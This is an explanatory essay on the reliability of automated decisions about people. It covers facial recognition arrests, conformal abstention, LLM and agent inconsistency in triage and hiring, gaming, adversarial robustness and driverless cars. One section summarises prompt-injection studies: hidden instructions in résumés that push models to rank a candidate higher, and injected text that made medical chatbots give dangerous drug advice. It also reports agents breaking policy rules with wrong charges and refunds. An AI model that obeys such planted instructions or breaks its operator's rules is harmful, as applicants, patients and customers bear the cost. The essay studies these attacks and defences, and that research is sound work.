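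West Fargo police reviewed the facial recognition match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, but a Fargo detective used it to get a warrant for Lipps's arrest. According to the lawsuit, he did not check her travel or financial records, and he ignored a neck tattoo that the woman in the bank footage didn't have. US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before being extradited to North Dakota to face eight felony charges. Prosecutors dismissed them all on 24 December. By then she had lost her home, car and belongings, as Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports.

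Fargo's police and city government acknowledged investigative errors in March 2026, but the police deny wrongdoing in the lawsuit, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) by CaraComp, a face recognition vendor. Clearview says its product is meant to provide leads. Other forces dispute that the technology is to blame. A New York police spokesman denied that his department had made false arrests based on matches, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*.

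The vendors are right that nobody should be arrested on a match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit over such an arrest and held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. But blaming the officer overlooks the search's effect on later evidence. When the search returns an innocent person, it does so because he looks like the suspect. If police then show a witness his photo beside less similar faces, the witness will probably choose him. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups.

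Such a line-up is weak evidence because the witness mostly confirms the resemblance that the software already found. Under Bayes' rule, two pieces of evidence each multiply the odds in full only if they are independent. Fingerprints or records of where the person was would add much more. Under a legal settlement, Detroit police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up.

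### Abstaining when neither decision is safe

A system with a single threshold has to choose between two actions even when the evidence is poor. Abstention adds a third option. Suppose the fraud check can refer a case to an investigator who always finds the truth. A referral counts as a loss of 0.3 units, a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongful cut as 4. If p is the probability of fraud, referral has a lower expected loss than leaving a recipient alone when p is above 0.3. It has a lower expected loss than cutting her off when (1 − p) × 4 is more than 0.3, or p is below 0.925. The agency should therefore leave people alone below 0.3, refer them between 0.3 and 0.925, and cut them off only above 0.925.

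Real investigators make mistakes, which makes referral less attractive than this. The cut-offs also depend on calibrated probabilities, just as a single threshold does.

Conformal prediction does not need calibrated probabilities. It can be added to almost any model and comes with a guarantee about how often the answer is wrong. Suppose the agency uses it on the people its check has flagged, and wants the answers the method keeps to include the correct outcome at least 90% of the time.

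1. The agency sets aside a calibration set of 999 flagged cases that it has fully investigated and that the model was not trained on.
2. For each case, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the true outcome from 1. The result is large when the model was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the 999 results and takes the 900th smallest as its cut-off, q. In general, with n cases and a permitted error rate α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This cut-off is the quantile.
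4. For a new person, it does the same subtraction for each possible outcome and keeps every outcome for which the result is no larger than q.

If q is 0.7, an outcome stays in the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.3. For someone with a 20% estimated risk of fraud, only "honest" remains, and for someone at 85%, only "fraudulent" does. At 50% both remain, so the system abstains.

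The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the results are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 900 places, which keeps the true outcome in the set. Ties can only raise this chance. The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, but a bad model produces more sets with both outcomes, and so more abstentions.

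### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over everyone, including people whose cases the system refers. A prediction set that contains both outcomes is always correct, so all the errors fall on the cases the system decides. If it refers 60 people out of 100 and 10 sets are wrong, those 10 errors are among the 40 people it decided about, an error rate of 25%.

The average can also hide poor results for one group. The sets could contain the truth for 95% of people with steady wages and only 45% of people with irregular wages, and if the second group made up a tenth of cases, the overall figure would still be 90%. The agency can calculate a separate cut-off for each group, or for honest and fraudulent people, but each calculation needs enough cases. With only eight calibration cases from a group, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest result, which doesn't exist, so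 the system has to abstain on everybody in the group. There is no calibration set of people exactly like a given individual, so the method can't guarantee that her own chance of a correct answer is 90%.

The guarantee also fails after a distribution shift. When employers change their wage reports, honest people get higher fraud scores than the honest people in the calibration set did. A new case is then no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration cases. If a quarter of new cases now exceed q, the sets contain the truth only 75% of the time, not the 90% still stated in the agency's documents. The agency will find out only after investigating enough new cases.

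### Who ends up in the abstained group

The UK police threshold is in effect a large test of abstention, since detectives have to use other methods when a search returns no candidate above it. Raising the threshold increased the share of such searches from 44% to 86%. The change protected people in the groups that the software most often returned by mistake, but it harmed victims whose cases lost a lead. Cases with only poor footage were probably the most likely to lose one, since Grother lists very poor image quality and long-term ageing among the main remaining causes of missed matches.

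Abstention in criminal justice could leave an agency with far more cases than its staff can review. If a court had abstained whenever self-consistency was below 0.7 in Cooper and colleagues' COMPAS experiments, it would have had to assess about half of its cases some other way. Those cases would not have come mainly from one racial group.

The people without a usable score may also be the ones who need help soonest. This is often true of patients who already have sepsis in their first hour. Epic's second model is not yet reliable then, so the hospital has to find these patients without it.

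## Language models and agents as decision-makers

A language model can recommend different outcomes when given the same case file twice, whereas a conventional scoring model gives the same score whenever it receives the same record. An agent, which is a language model that can use tools such as databases, web search or a payment system, can also take different steps each time. A claimant's outcome may then depend on when somebody ran the system and how they phrased the request.

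### Why the same case can get different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If token i has probability p_i at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T its probability is

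p_i^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p_j^(1/T) over all tokens j)

If a model gives "approve" a probability of 60% and "refuse" 40% at a temperature of 1, it refuses four in ten identical applicants on average. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of refusal falls to 0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the probability of refusal.

Some variation remains even at temperature zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes it partly to rounding. Computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. Users also can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through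 a problem in writing before they answer.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) tested leading models by repeating the same questions at temperature zero, and again with a random string added to the prompt. It reports that the models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. The questions were not benefit claims, but at a 2% rate, a rerun would change the result for about 2,000 people at an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year.

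The prompt, meaning all the text a model receives, is another source of variation. A scoring model has a fixed set of inputs, so it can't react to a claimant's tone of voice. A language model reads everything, and any of it can shift the probabilities, including the order of the documents and details that have nothing to do with the case. (Instructions that someone hides in a document can do so too, but that is deliberate manipulation.)

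Random variation is easy to mistake for an effect of the prompt. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models answer three questions about each of ten contracts three times, giving 90 labels per condition. Changing the amount or order of the requested output changed 7 and 5 of the labels from Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash. But 6 and 9 labels also changed when the prompt stayed the same. A researcher who ran each version only once could have attributed mostly random changes to the order of the output.

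The model itself can also change. Employers and agencies often rent access to a model that another company runs, and if that company replaces the model, the customer's existing test results are for the old one. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical hiring system. They warn that a company building on someone else's model may struggle to get the technical information it needs before and after launch.

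### Medical triage

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a patient is described changes the care that models recommend. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite 1,954 medical cases, including questions that patients had posted online. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender. For 295 cases, other versions made the tone more emotional and colloquial, or more hesitant.

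Five models then answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, whether she needed to see a clinician in person, and whether she needed a test or referral. Ten doctors answered the same questions for about a third of the cases. The majority view of three doctors on the original version counted as correct.

GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original versions, and the doctors 90.5%. When the tone became more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was the least accurate on the original versions, but its accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points. The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did.

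GPT-4o might have changed the medical facts when it changed the tone, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across all four kinds of rewrite.

| Question | Doctors | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | MedGemma-27B | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
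| Manage at home | +0.5 | −2.2 | −4.6 | −3.7 | −6.9 | −0.7 |
| See a clinician | +0.5 | −6.0 | −2.5 | −0.2 | −16.3 | −12.5 |
| Test or referral | +1.4 | −2.6 | −3.4 | +0.1 | −15.6 | −19.5 |
| All three | +0.8 | −3.6 | −3.5 | −1.3 | −13.0 | −14.2 |

This selection favours the doctors, because it drops the cases in which their majority changed. The table therefore doesn't prove that tone has no effect on doctors, but it does show that models changed their answers in cases where most doctors saw no reason to. Random variation probably explains little of the fall, since the researchers took the majority answer from three runs of each model. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to newer models.

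OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the general public in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. It recommended too little urgency, the more dangerous kind of mistake, in 52% of emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. It also recommended too much urgency in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The tests were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure how often real users get bad advice.

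epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the odds of a less urgent recommendation rose by a factor of 11.7 when the description played down the symptoms. If 10% of recommendations would otherwise have been less urgent, that increase would raise the share to 57%. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender, although a test with 60 cases could miss a small one.

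Giving the model less freedom seems to help. *ALLMTS* (2026) ran several triage systems ten times each on 50 scenarios. A model that could search the web changed its answer between runs on 13 of them. A system that carried out a written medical guideline step by step was right on all ten runs for 47 scenarios, compared with 43 for a version that only read the guideline and then answered. None of these three studies measured what clinicians would have done with the wrong advice.

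### Hiring and legal judgments

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gave four language models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was stronger. All four picked the stronger candidate significantly more often when that candidate's résumé came second. An applicant's chances could therefore depend on the order in which someone uploaded the files.

An employer can avoid this by having the model score each résumé separately and then ranking the candidates by score. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) uses this approach to isolate the effect of presentation. It rewrites a résumé without changing the candidate's qualifications and checks whether the ranking of two candidates reverses.

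However, separate scores are harder to interpret. *Can AI Judge You?* found that separate scores responded best to differences in qualifications, but that the same score meant different things on different models. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés. One of them, GPT-5.1, gave the highest average scores, so the models may have differed in strictness as well as in whom they preferred. If a supplier switches to a stricter model without telling the employer, and the employer keeps its cut-off at 70, the employer will reject people it would have shortlisted before the switch.

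In one study, a reviewer could not have relied on the thoroughness of a model's written explanation to find its wrong answers. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. People rated how comprehensive the reasoning was in 60 outputs, and the ratings had almost no relationship with whether the model had predicted the court's decision correctly (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be perfect). Sixty outputs are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

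### Measuring the reliability of agents

An agent that handles a benefit claim might look up the claimant's earnings, request a missing document and enter a decision. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the usual measure, the share of tasks an agent completes, is not enough to judge whether the agent is dependable. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics.

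| Dimension | Question | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Success or failure over five runs; similarity in the types and order of actions; variation in resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Accuracy with faulty tools, altered data formats or reworded instructions, each divided by ordinary accuracy |
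| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration; how often successes get higher confidence than failures; the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without violations; severity of the violations that occur |

The formula for outcome consistency starts from the share of runs, p, in which the agent succeeds at a task. The variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

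1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in 9 out of 10 runs of a task scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, and one that succeeds in 5 out of 10 scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. The researchers average these scores over all tasks. The preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, so its consistency figures are too low.

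Two agents can each succeed 75% of the time but differ widely in consistency. An agent that always succeeds at the same three-quarters of its tasks and always fails at the rest has a consistency of 1, while an agent with a 75% chance of success on every task has a consistency of 0.25. The second agent is easier to improve, because the majority of five independent runs would be right about 90% of the time. Rerunning the first agent would change nothing, so the same people would always get the wrong decision. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, one model gave consistent labels for 24 of 30 questions and another for 25, but three of the first model's consistent labels and four of the second's were wrong.

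### What the reliability tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which the agent checks identities, applies company policy and issues refunds. τ-bench is closer to benefits administration than GAIA is, but the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained errors.

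Reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of new models. Across the agents on Princeton's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, and the least accurate agent scores 0.80 on this measure because it fails so consistently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

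The newest models tested included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a combined consistency score of 0.61 on one set of tasks and 0.84 on the other. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Companies have since released newer models, and the team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8.

These results seem to conflict with the finding in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that more accurate models also answer reworded questions more consistently. But Rabanser and colleagues also measured variation in actions and costs, and whether the agent's confidence was justified. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but no current agent is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

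Most agents coped well with altered data formats and faulty tools. On the leaderboard, scores for tool faults range from 0.81 to 1.00, and most are at least 0.95. But the test may have been too easy. It introduced a fault in 20% of tool calls and allowed up to three retries, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. In the published pseudocode, the test software makes these retries itself. If it ran that way, only about 2% of calls would have left the agent with a fault to handle (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

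Agents handled reworded instructions less well, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. They lost more accuracy on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that a misunderstanding does less damage when only a few actions are possible. On an open-ended task, an agent that misreads the request may start a different search and build every later step on it. An agency could therefore make an agent safer by limiting it to a few permitted actions.

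The findings on predictability weaken the case for abstention. Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate but not consistently better at recognising which tasks they got wrong. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, although Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. If an agency referred to its staff the cases where the AI agent was least confident, it would catch few more errors than by referring cases at random.

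Newer agents broke fewer rules. Most violations were minor, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for violations, so the count includes its errors. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%.

### How errors build up over many steps

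If an agent has to complete 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. For a 95% chance of finishing without an error, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

Errors are often not independent. An agent might misread 1% of case files at the start and get all 50 steps wrong in those cases, but make no mistakes in the others. Each step is then right 99% of the time, and 99% of cases finish without an error. The people in the remaining 1% get decisions based entirely on wrong steps, and checks that rely on the same misreading won't reveal the problem.

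Agents can also recover from errors. If an agent notices and fixes 80% of its mistakes, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of completing a 50-step task correctly rises to 90%. This works for a failed database search, which the agent can repeat, but not for a payment that has already left the account or a mistake that produces no error message.

Results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, also suggest that assuming a constant error rate is too simple. In May 2026, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, but an 80% chance only on tasks of about three hours. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour of work, the task length for 80% success would be about a third of that for 50% success, or at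 least five hours. The three-hour estimate is lower, probably because some short tasks are hard for reasons other than their length. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and its tasks are mostly software work. Still, the gap is a good reason not to trust an agent with the longest tasks it can sometimes complete.

### Are people more consistent?

Human decision-makers are inconsistent too, so variation alone doesn't make a language model worse than the official it would replace. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that most judges made the same decision in similar cases 60% to 80% of the time, and that agreement between different judges was only slightly better than chance.

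The language models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when given identical questions. The judges appear far less consistent, but their cases were only similar, and the differences between cases may have justified different decisions. A fair comparison would give a judge the same case twice without her recognising it, which is difficult to arrange.

The triage experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues comes closer, because doctors and models answered the same questions. About three doctors answered each version of a question, and the majority answer on the original version counted as correct. The doctors' score of 90.5% therefore implies that they split two to one on roughly 28% of the decisions. Doctors disagreed fairly often, but rewriting the description moved the models further from the doctors' original judgment in cases where the doctors' majority stayed the same.

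Human disagreement can also be useful. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable in law. The models' answers were mostly within the range of human answers but often varied much less. When asked how much notice a landlord should give, for example, most models answered 24. Such agreement means tenants in the same position are treated alike, but, as with shared hiring models, a second opinion from another model may well repeat the first one's mistake.

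## Inputs altered on purpose

People sometimes alter a decision system's inputs to change its decision. They can alter the case itself, a model's training data, or text that a language model may follow as an instruction. The consequences often fall on someone other than the person who gains.

### Three places to interfere

The simplest way to alter an input is to lie, for example by overstating income on a loan form. A lender who believes the lie loses money if the applicant can't repay, and honest borrowers may later face higher interest rates. A subtler method is the adversarial example, which Nolte and colleagues describe as an input modified to change a model's output, often in ways that people can't detect. In an image, tiny changes to many pixels can be enough. Altered inputs can also harm strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car that misread an altered road sign.

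Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from. If a fraud ring got enough of its claims recorded as honest, a model trained on those records would learn to pass similar claims. If someone mislabelled honest claims as fraudulent, the model would learn to flag similar claims from innocent people. Poisoned data can affect everyone the model is later used on, whereas an altered case affects only one decision. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* raises a similar concern that attackers could manipulate medical models through further training. Confirmed cases of poisoning in decisions about people are hard to find, and poisoning would also be hard to recognise because training data contains so many accidental labelling errors.

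Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the case as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction that someone has put in a document. A job applicant who does this gains at the expense of the people ranked below her. In medicine, the person harmed could be a patient whose conversation someone else has altered. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated this in 216 conversations with commercial models in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials, and in 91.7% of the most dangerous scenarios, which included drugs such as thalidomide that are unsafe in pregnancy. The simulation doesn't show how easily an attacker could access a real patient's conversation.

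### Gaming and real improvement

People can change their behaviour to suit a decision rule without cheating. For example, paying off a debt can raise a borrower's credit score and also leaves her better able to repay the next loan. But creditworthy Americans also open a certain number of credit lines in a set period just to raise their scores, according to Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*.

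Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference by cause and effect. Gaming changes the prediction but not the outcome that the lender cares about, while improvement changes both. They measure improvement across a population as

improvement = average true outcome after people adapt − average true outcome before

If 80 of 100 borrowers would have repaid before the lender introduced its rule and 85 repay after adapting to it, the repayment rate has improved by 5 percentage points. If all their scores rise but the number who repay stays at 80, the borrowers have only gamed the rule.

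It is often hard to tell in advance whether a decision rule will lead people to improve or only to look better. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule encourages real improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers just happen to contribute more, other applicants can copy them without getting any better. Past data may fit both explanations, and the researchers prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving this causal problem. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that earlier methods for separating the two rely on domain knowledge that is often unavailable.

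The word "gaming" also implies a moral judgement, usually the institution's. If a triage model underrates the urgency of emotional messages, a patient might rewrite hers in a flatter tone. This definition counts that as gaming because her illness hasn't changed, even though she is only correcting for the model's mistake.

### What it costs to guard against gaming

Institutions often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming, but secrecy also stops honest people from checking how a system judged them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured the effect of disclosing the rules in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their app imitated lenders that base credit limits on how people use their phones. It paid participants if it classified them as, for example, having a high income. When the researchers disclosed the rule, the performance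 of standard models fell by 23% on average.

The researchers also developed a model designed to withstand gaming. They first paid people to change particular habits, which showed how hard each habit was to fake, and then built the model to account for this. Outgoing calls and texts, for example, were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. Disclosing this model's rule reduced performance by only about 8%. The participants were competing for small rewards rather than loans, so real borrowers might try harder. Still, the result weakens the argument that a rule has to be secret to work.

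Keeping the decision rule secret also makes it harder for people to respond sensibly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that participants in the Kenyan experiment who didn't know the rule's details often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

A lender can instead raise its threshold, but honest people pay for that. Suppose it accepts scores of 600 or more and discovers that applicants can cheaply add 50 points. If it raises the threshold to 650, a reliable borrower with a score of 620 has to use the same tricks to get a loan she already deserved. Milli and colleagues call this cost the social burden:

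social burden = average, over all qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could get accepted

"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" proves that, under certain assumptions about costs, a lender that becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming always increases the burden on qualified applicants. This burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap widens as the lender's accuracy improves.

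*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) presents a more optimistic model, in which people can choose between gaming and improvement, and a stricter threshold encourages them to improve. Both results can be right, because a stricter threshold may motivate a borrower who can afford to pay down her debts but shuts out one who can't.

### Hidden text in job applications

The best evidence of real attempts comes from hiring. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software can extract but people can't see. They flagged 2,030, or about 1%. Over 90% of these hid only information, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from a job advertisement, and no instructions. Some dated from 2019, before screening by language models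 was common, so those applicants were probably trying to fool keyword matching. They found none of the mathematically optimised attacks that researchers develop in laboratories.

The researchers call 1% a lower bound, but the true rate could be lower or higher. Their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the résumés their main detector flagged were false alarms. They checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but that result is consistent with hidden text in up to about 3% of that group.

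Other estimates vary widely. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star (2025). The company's head of AI told The Independent that the share of all résumés with hidden text is probably in single digits. In a survey of 1,200 US job seekers by the hiring platform Greenhouse, 41% said they had used hidden text, but Greenhouse estimates that 1% of applications contain it. Someone who used hidden text in only one application still counts toward the 41%, and some respondents may have misunderstood the question.

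*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The increase came from a larger total number of résumés, since the share with hidden text fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% over that period.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately didn't test whether the hidden text affected anyone's chances. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested a similar tactic in the laboratory. They added one sentence to one résumé and had two models rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job. The sentence either praised the candidate or instructed the model to favour her. In some tests all ten candidates had equal experience, and in others half had ten years and half had five. The table shows how many places the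 candidate gained on average.

| Candidate with the added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the others | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| One of the five stronger | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| One of the five weaker | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

When one candidate moves up a place, somebody else moves down. The researchers conclude that weaker candidates can "occasionally" overtake stronger ones, but this understates the result for DeepSeek. Any five of ten candidates must rank eighth or better on average, so a gain of 6.5 places moves a weaker candidate to about first or second, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience.

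The advantage shrinks as more applicants use the tactic. When all the candidates were equal, DeepSeek's gains fell to almost nothing once about 80% of the résumés contained the sentence. The experiment covered one job and two models that are no longer current, with no human reviewer. It shows how the tactic can work, but not how often it gets anyone hired.

### Checking the input

An input check looks for signs of tampering before a model evaluates the case. hireEZ's main detector looks for text that is tiny or blends into the background, then uses a language model to judge whether somebody hid it on purpose. A second, slower detector compares an image of the page with the text that software extracts from it. Researchers checked 100 résumés that both detectors had flagged, and all of them contained deliberately hidden text. When only the main detector flagged a résumé, it was correct 60%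 of the time, compared with 48% when only the slower one did.

General-purpose detectors did much worse in a test where 1% of résumés had hidden text. One found 87% of those résumés, but it flagged so many honest applicants that only 0.9% of its flags were correct, no better than picking résumés at random.

A false alarm can harm the applicant. One company rejected a candidate with relevant experience and barred him from applying again after it found a hidden prompt, according to El Balad's *الـCV لم يعد مجرد خبرات.. متقدمون يخفون أوامر سرية لخداع أنظمة التوظيف*. But the detectors at hireEZ also flagged decorative text and fragments of watermarks, and Kingery reports that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. An employer could score only what a human reader can see on the page, which would remove the advantage of hiding text without accusing anyone.

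*ResumeShield* (2026) proposes channel separation, which aims to keep a candidate's text out of the part of the input that the model treats as instructions. This is a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't protect against hidden keywords, which make up most of what applicants hide, because keywords are information rather than instructions.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer looks for small changes to each training example that would make the model wrong, then trains the model on the altered examples. In symbols:

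min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is the change to the input x, r is the largest change the developer wants protection against, and ℓ is the loss, as before. Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst small change to each person's data, rather than for the worst mix of people, as distributionally robust training does.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, considered adversarial training the most successful practical defence at the time. However, a model that resists the attacks it was tested against may still be vulnerable to others. Researchers have repeatedly used stronger attacks to break defences that had seemed to work.

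### A guarantee against small changes

Certified robustness means a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the result for a given input. Cohen and colleagues obtain one by randomized smoothing, which works with any model:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each, with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Return the most common result.

Let p_A be the probability of the most common result on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed result can't change as long as the alteration is smaller than the radius

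R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a greyscale image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to an alteration of size 0.64 could change one pixel by 64% of the full range, or 100 pixels by 6.4% each.

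The proof works because a small alteration barely changes the distribution of noisy copies. With two possible results, the probability of the leading result after an alteration of size d is at least Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This lower bound falls to 50% at d = 0.64, the point at which the majority could change.

In practice, the developer has to estimate p_A from a limited number of copies and use a cautious lower bound, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The limited number of copies also limits the radius to around 4σ, according to *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020). More noise allows a larger radius but makes the input harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on a large collection of photographs, a model with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of unaltered images, and provably right on 49% of images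 under any alteration smaller than 0.5. A model with σ = 1 was right on 44% of unaltered images, and provably right on 12% under any alteration smaller than 3.

### Why a certificate doesn't stop a forgery

A certificate guarantees that the result stays the same, even if that result is wrong. It also covers both lies and real changes. Suppose a lender's model measures income in units of £10,000. A radius of 0.64 then means that raising the stated income by less than £6,400, with everything else unchanged, can't turn a refusal into an approval, whether the applicant lied or got a real pay rise.

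Forging a payslip usually changes the image by far more than the radius. Redrawing a single digit might turn 100 white pixels black, which is an alteration of size 10. Even a much larger radius wouldn't help, because a model that reads the forged figure correctly hasn't made an error. The lender can detect the forgery only by comparing the payslip with something the forger doesn't control, such as the employer's payroll records. Those records can be out of date, so if they disagree with the payslip, the lender should ask the applicant to explain before refusing her.

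## Automated driving: decisions carried out before anyone can review them

A driverless car that misjudges a pedestrian may hit her within seconds. No appeal can undo the injury, so developers can only prevent such errors or limit the harm the errors cause. A lender that doubts a payslip, by contrast, can ask the applicant to explain it before refusing her. The person affected by a driverless car's error is often someone on foot or in another vehicle who never agreed to deal with the system.

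### From sensors to brakes

An automated driving system constantly repeats a loop of five steps. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes them for a test car that Uber ran in Tempe, Arizona. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

1. The car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
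2. The software classifies each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
3. It predicts where the object will go, based on the label and the object's earlier positions.
4. It plans a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions.
5. The car acts on the plan by steering, braking or accelerating.

Each step relies on the one before it, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong prediction and then to a plan to drive where somebody is about to be. The next pass through the loop may correct the mistake, but that only helps if the car still has room to brake.

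### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the Uber car was travelling at about 44 mph when a 49-year-old woman walked her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

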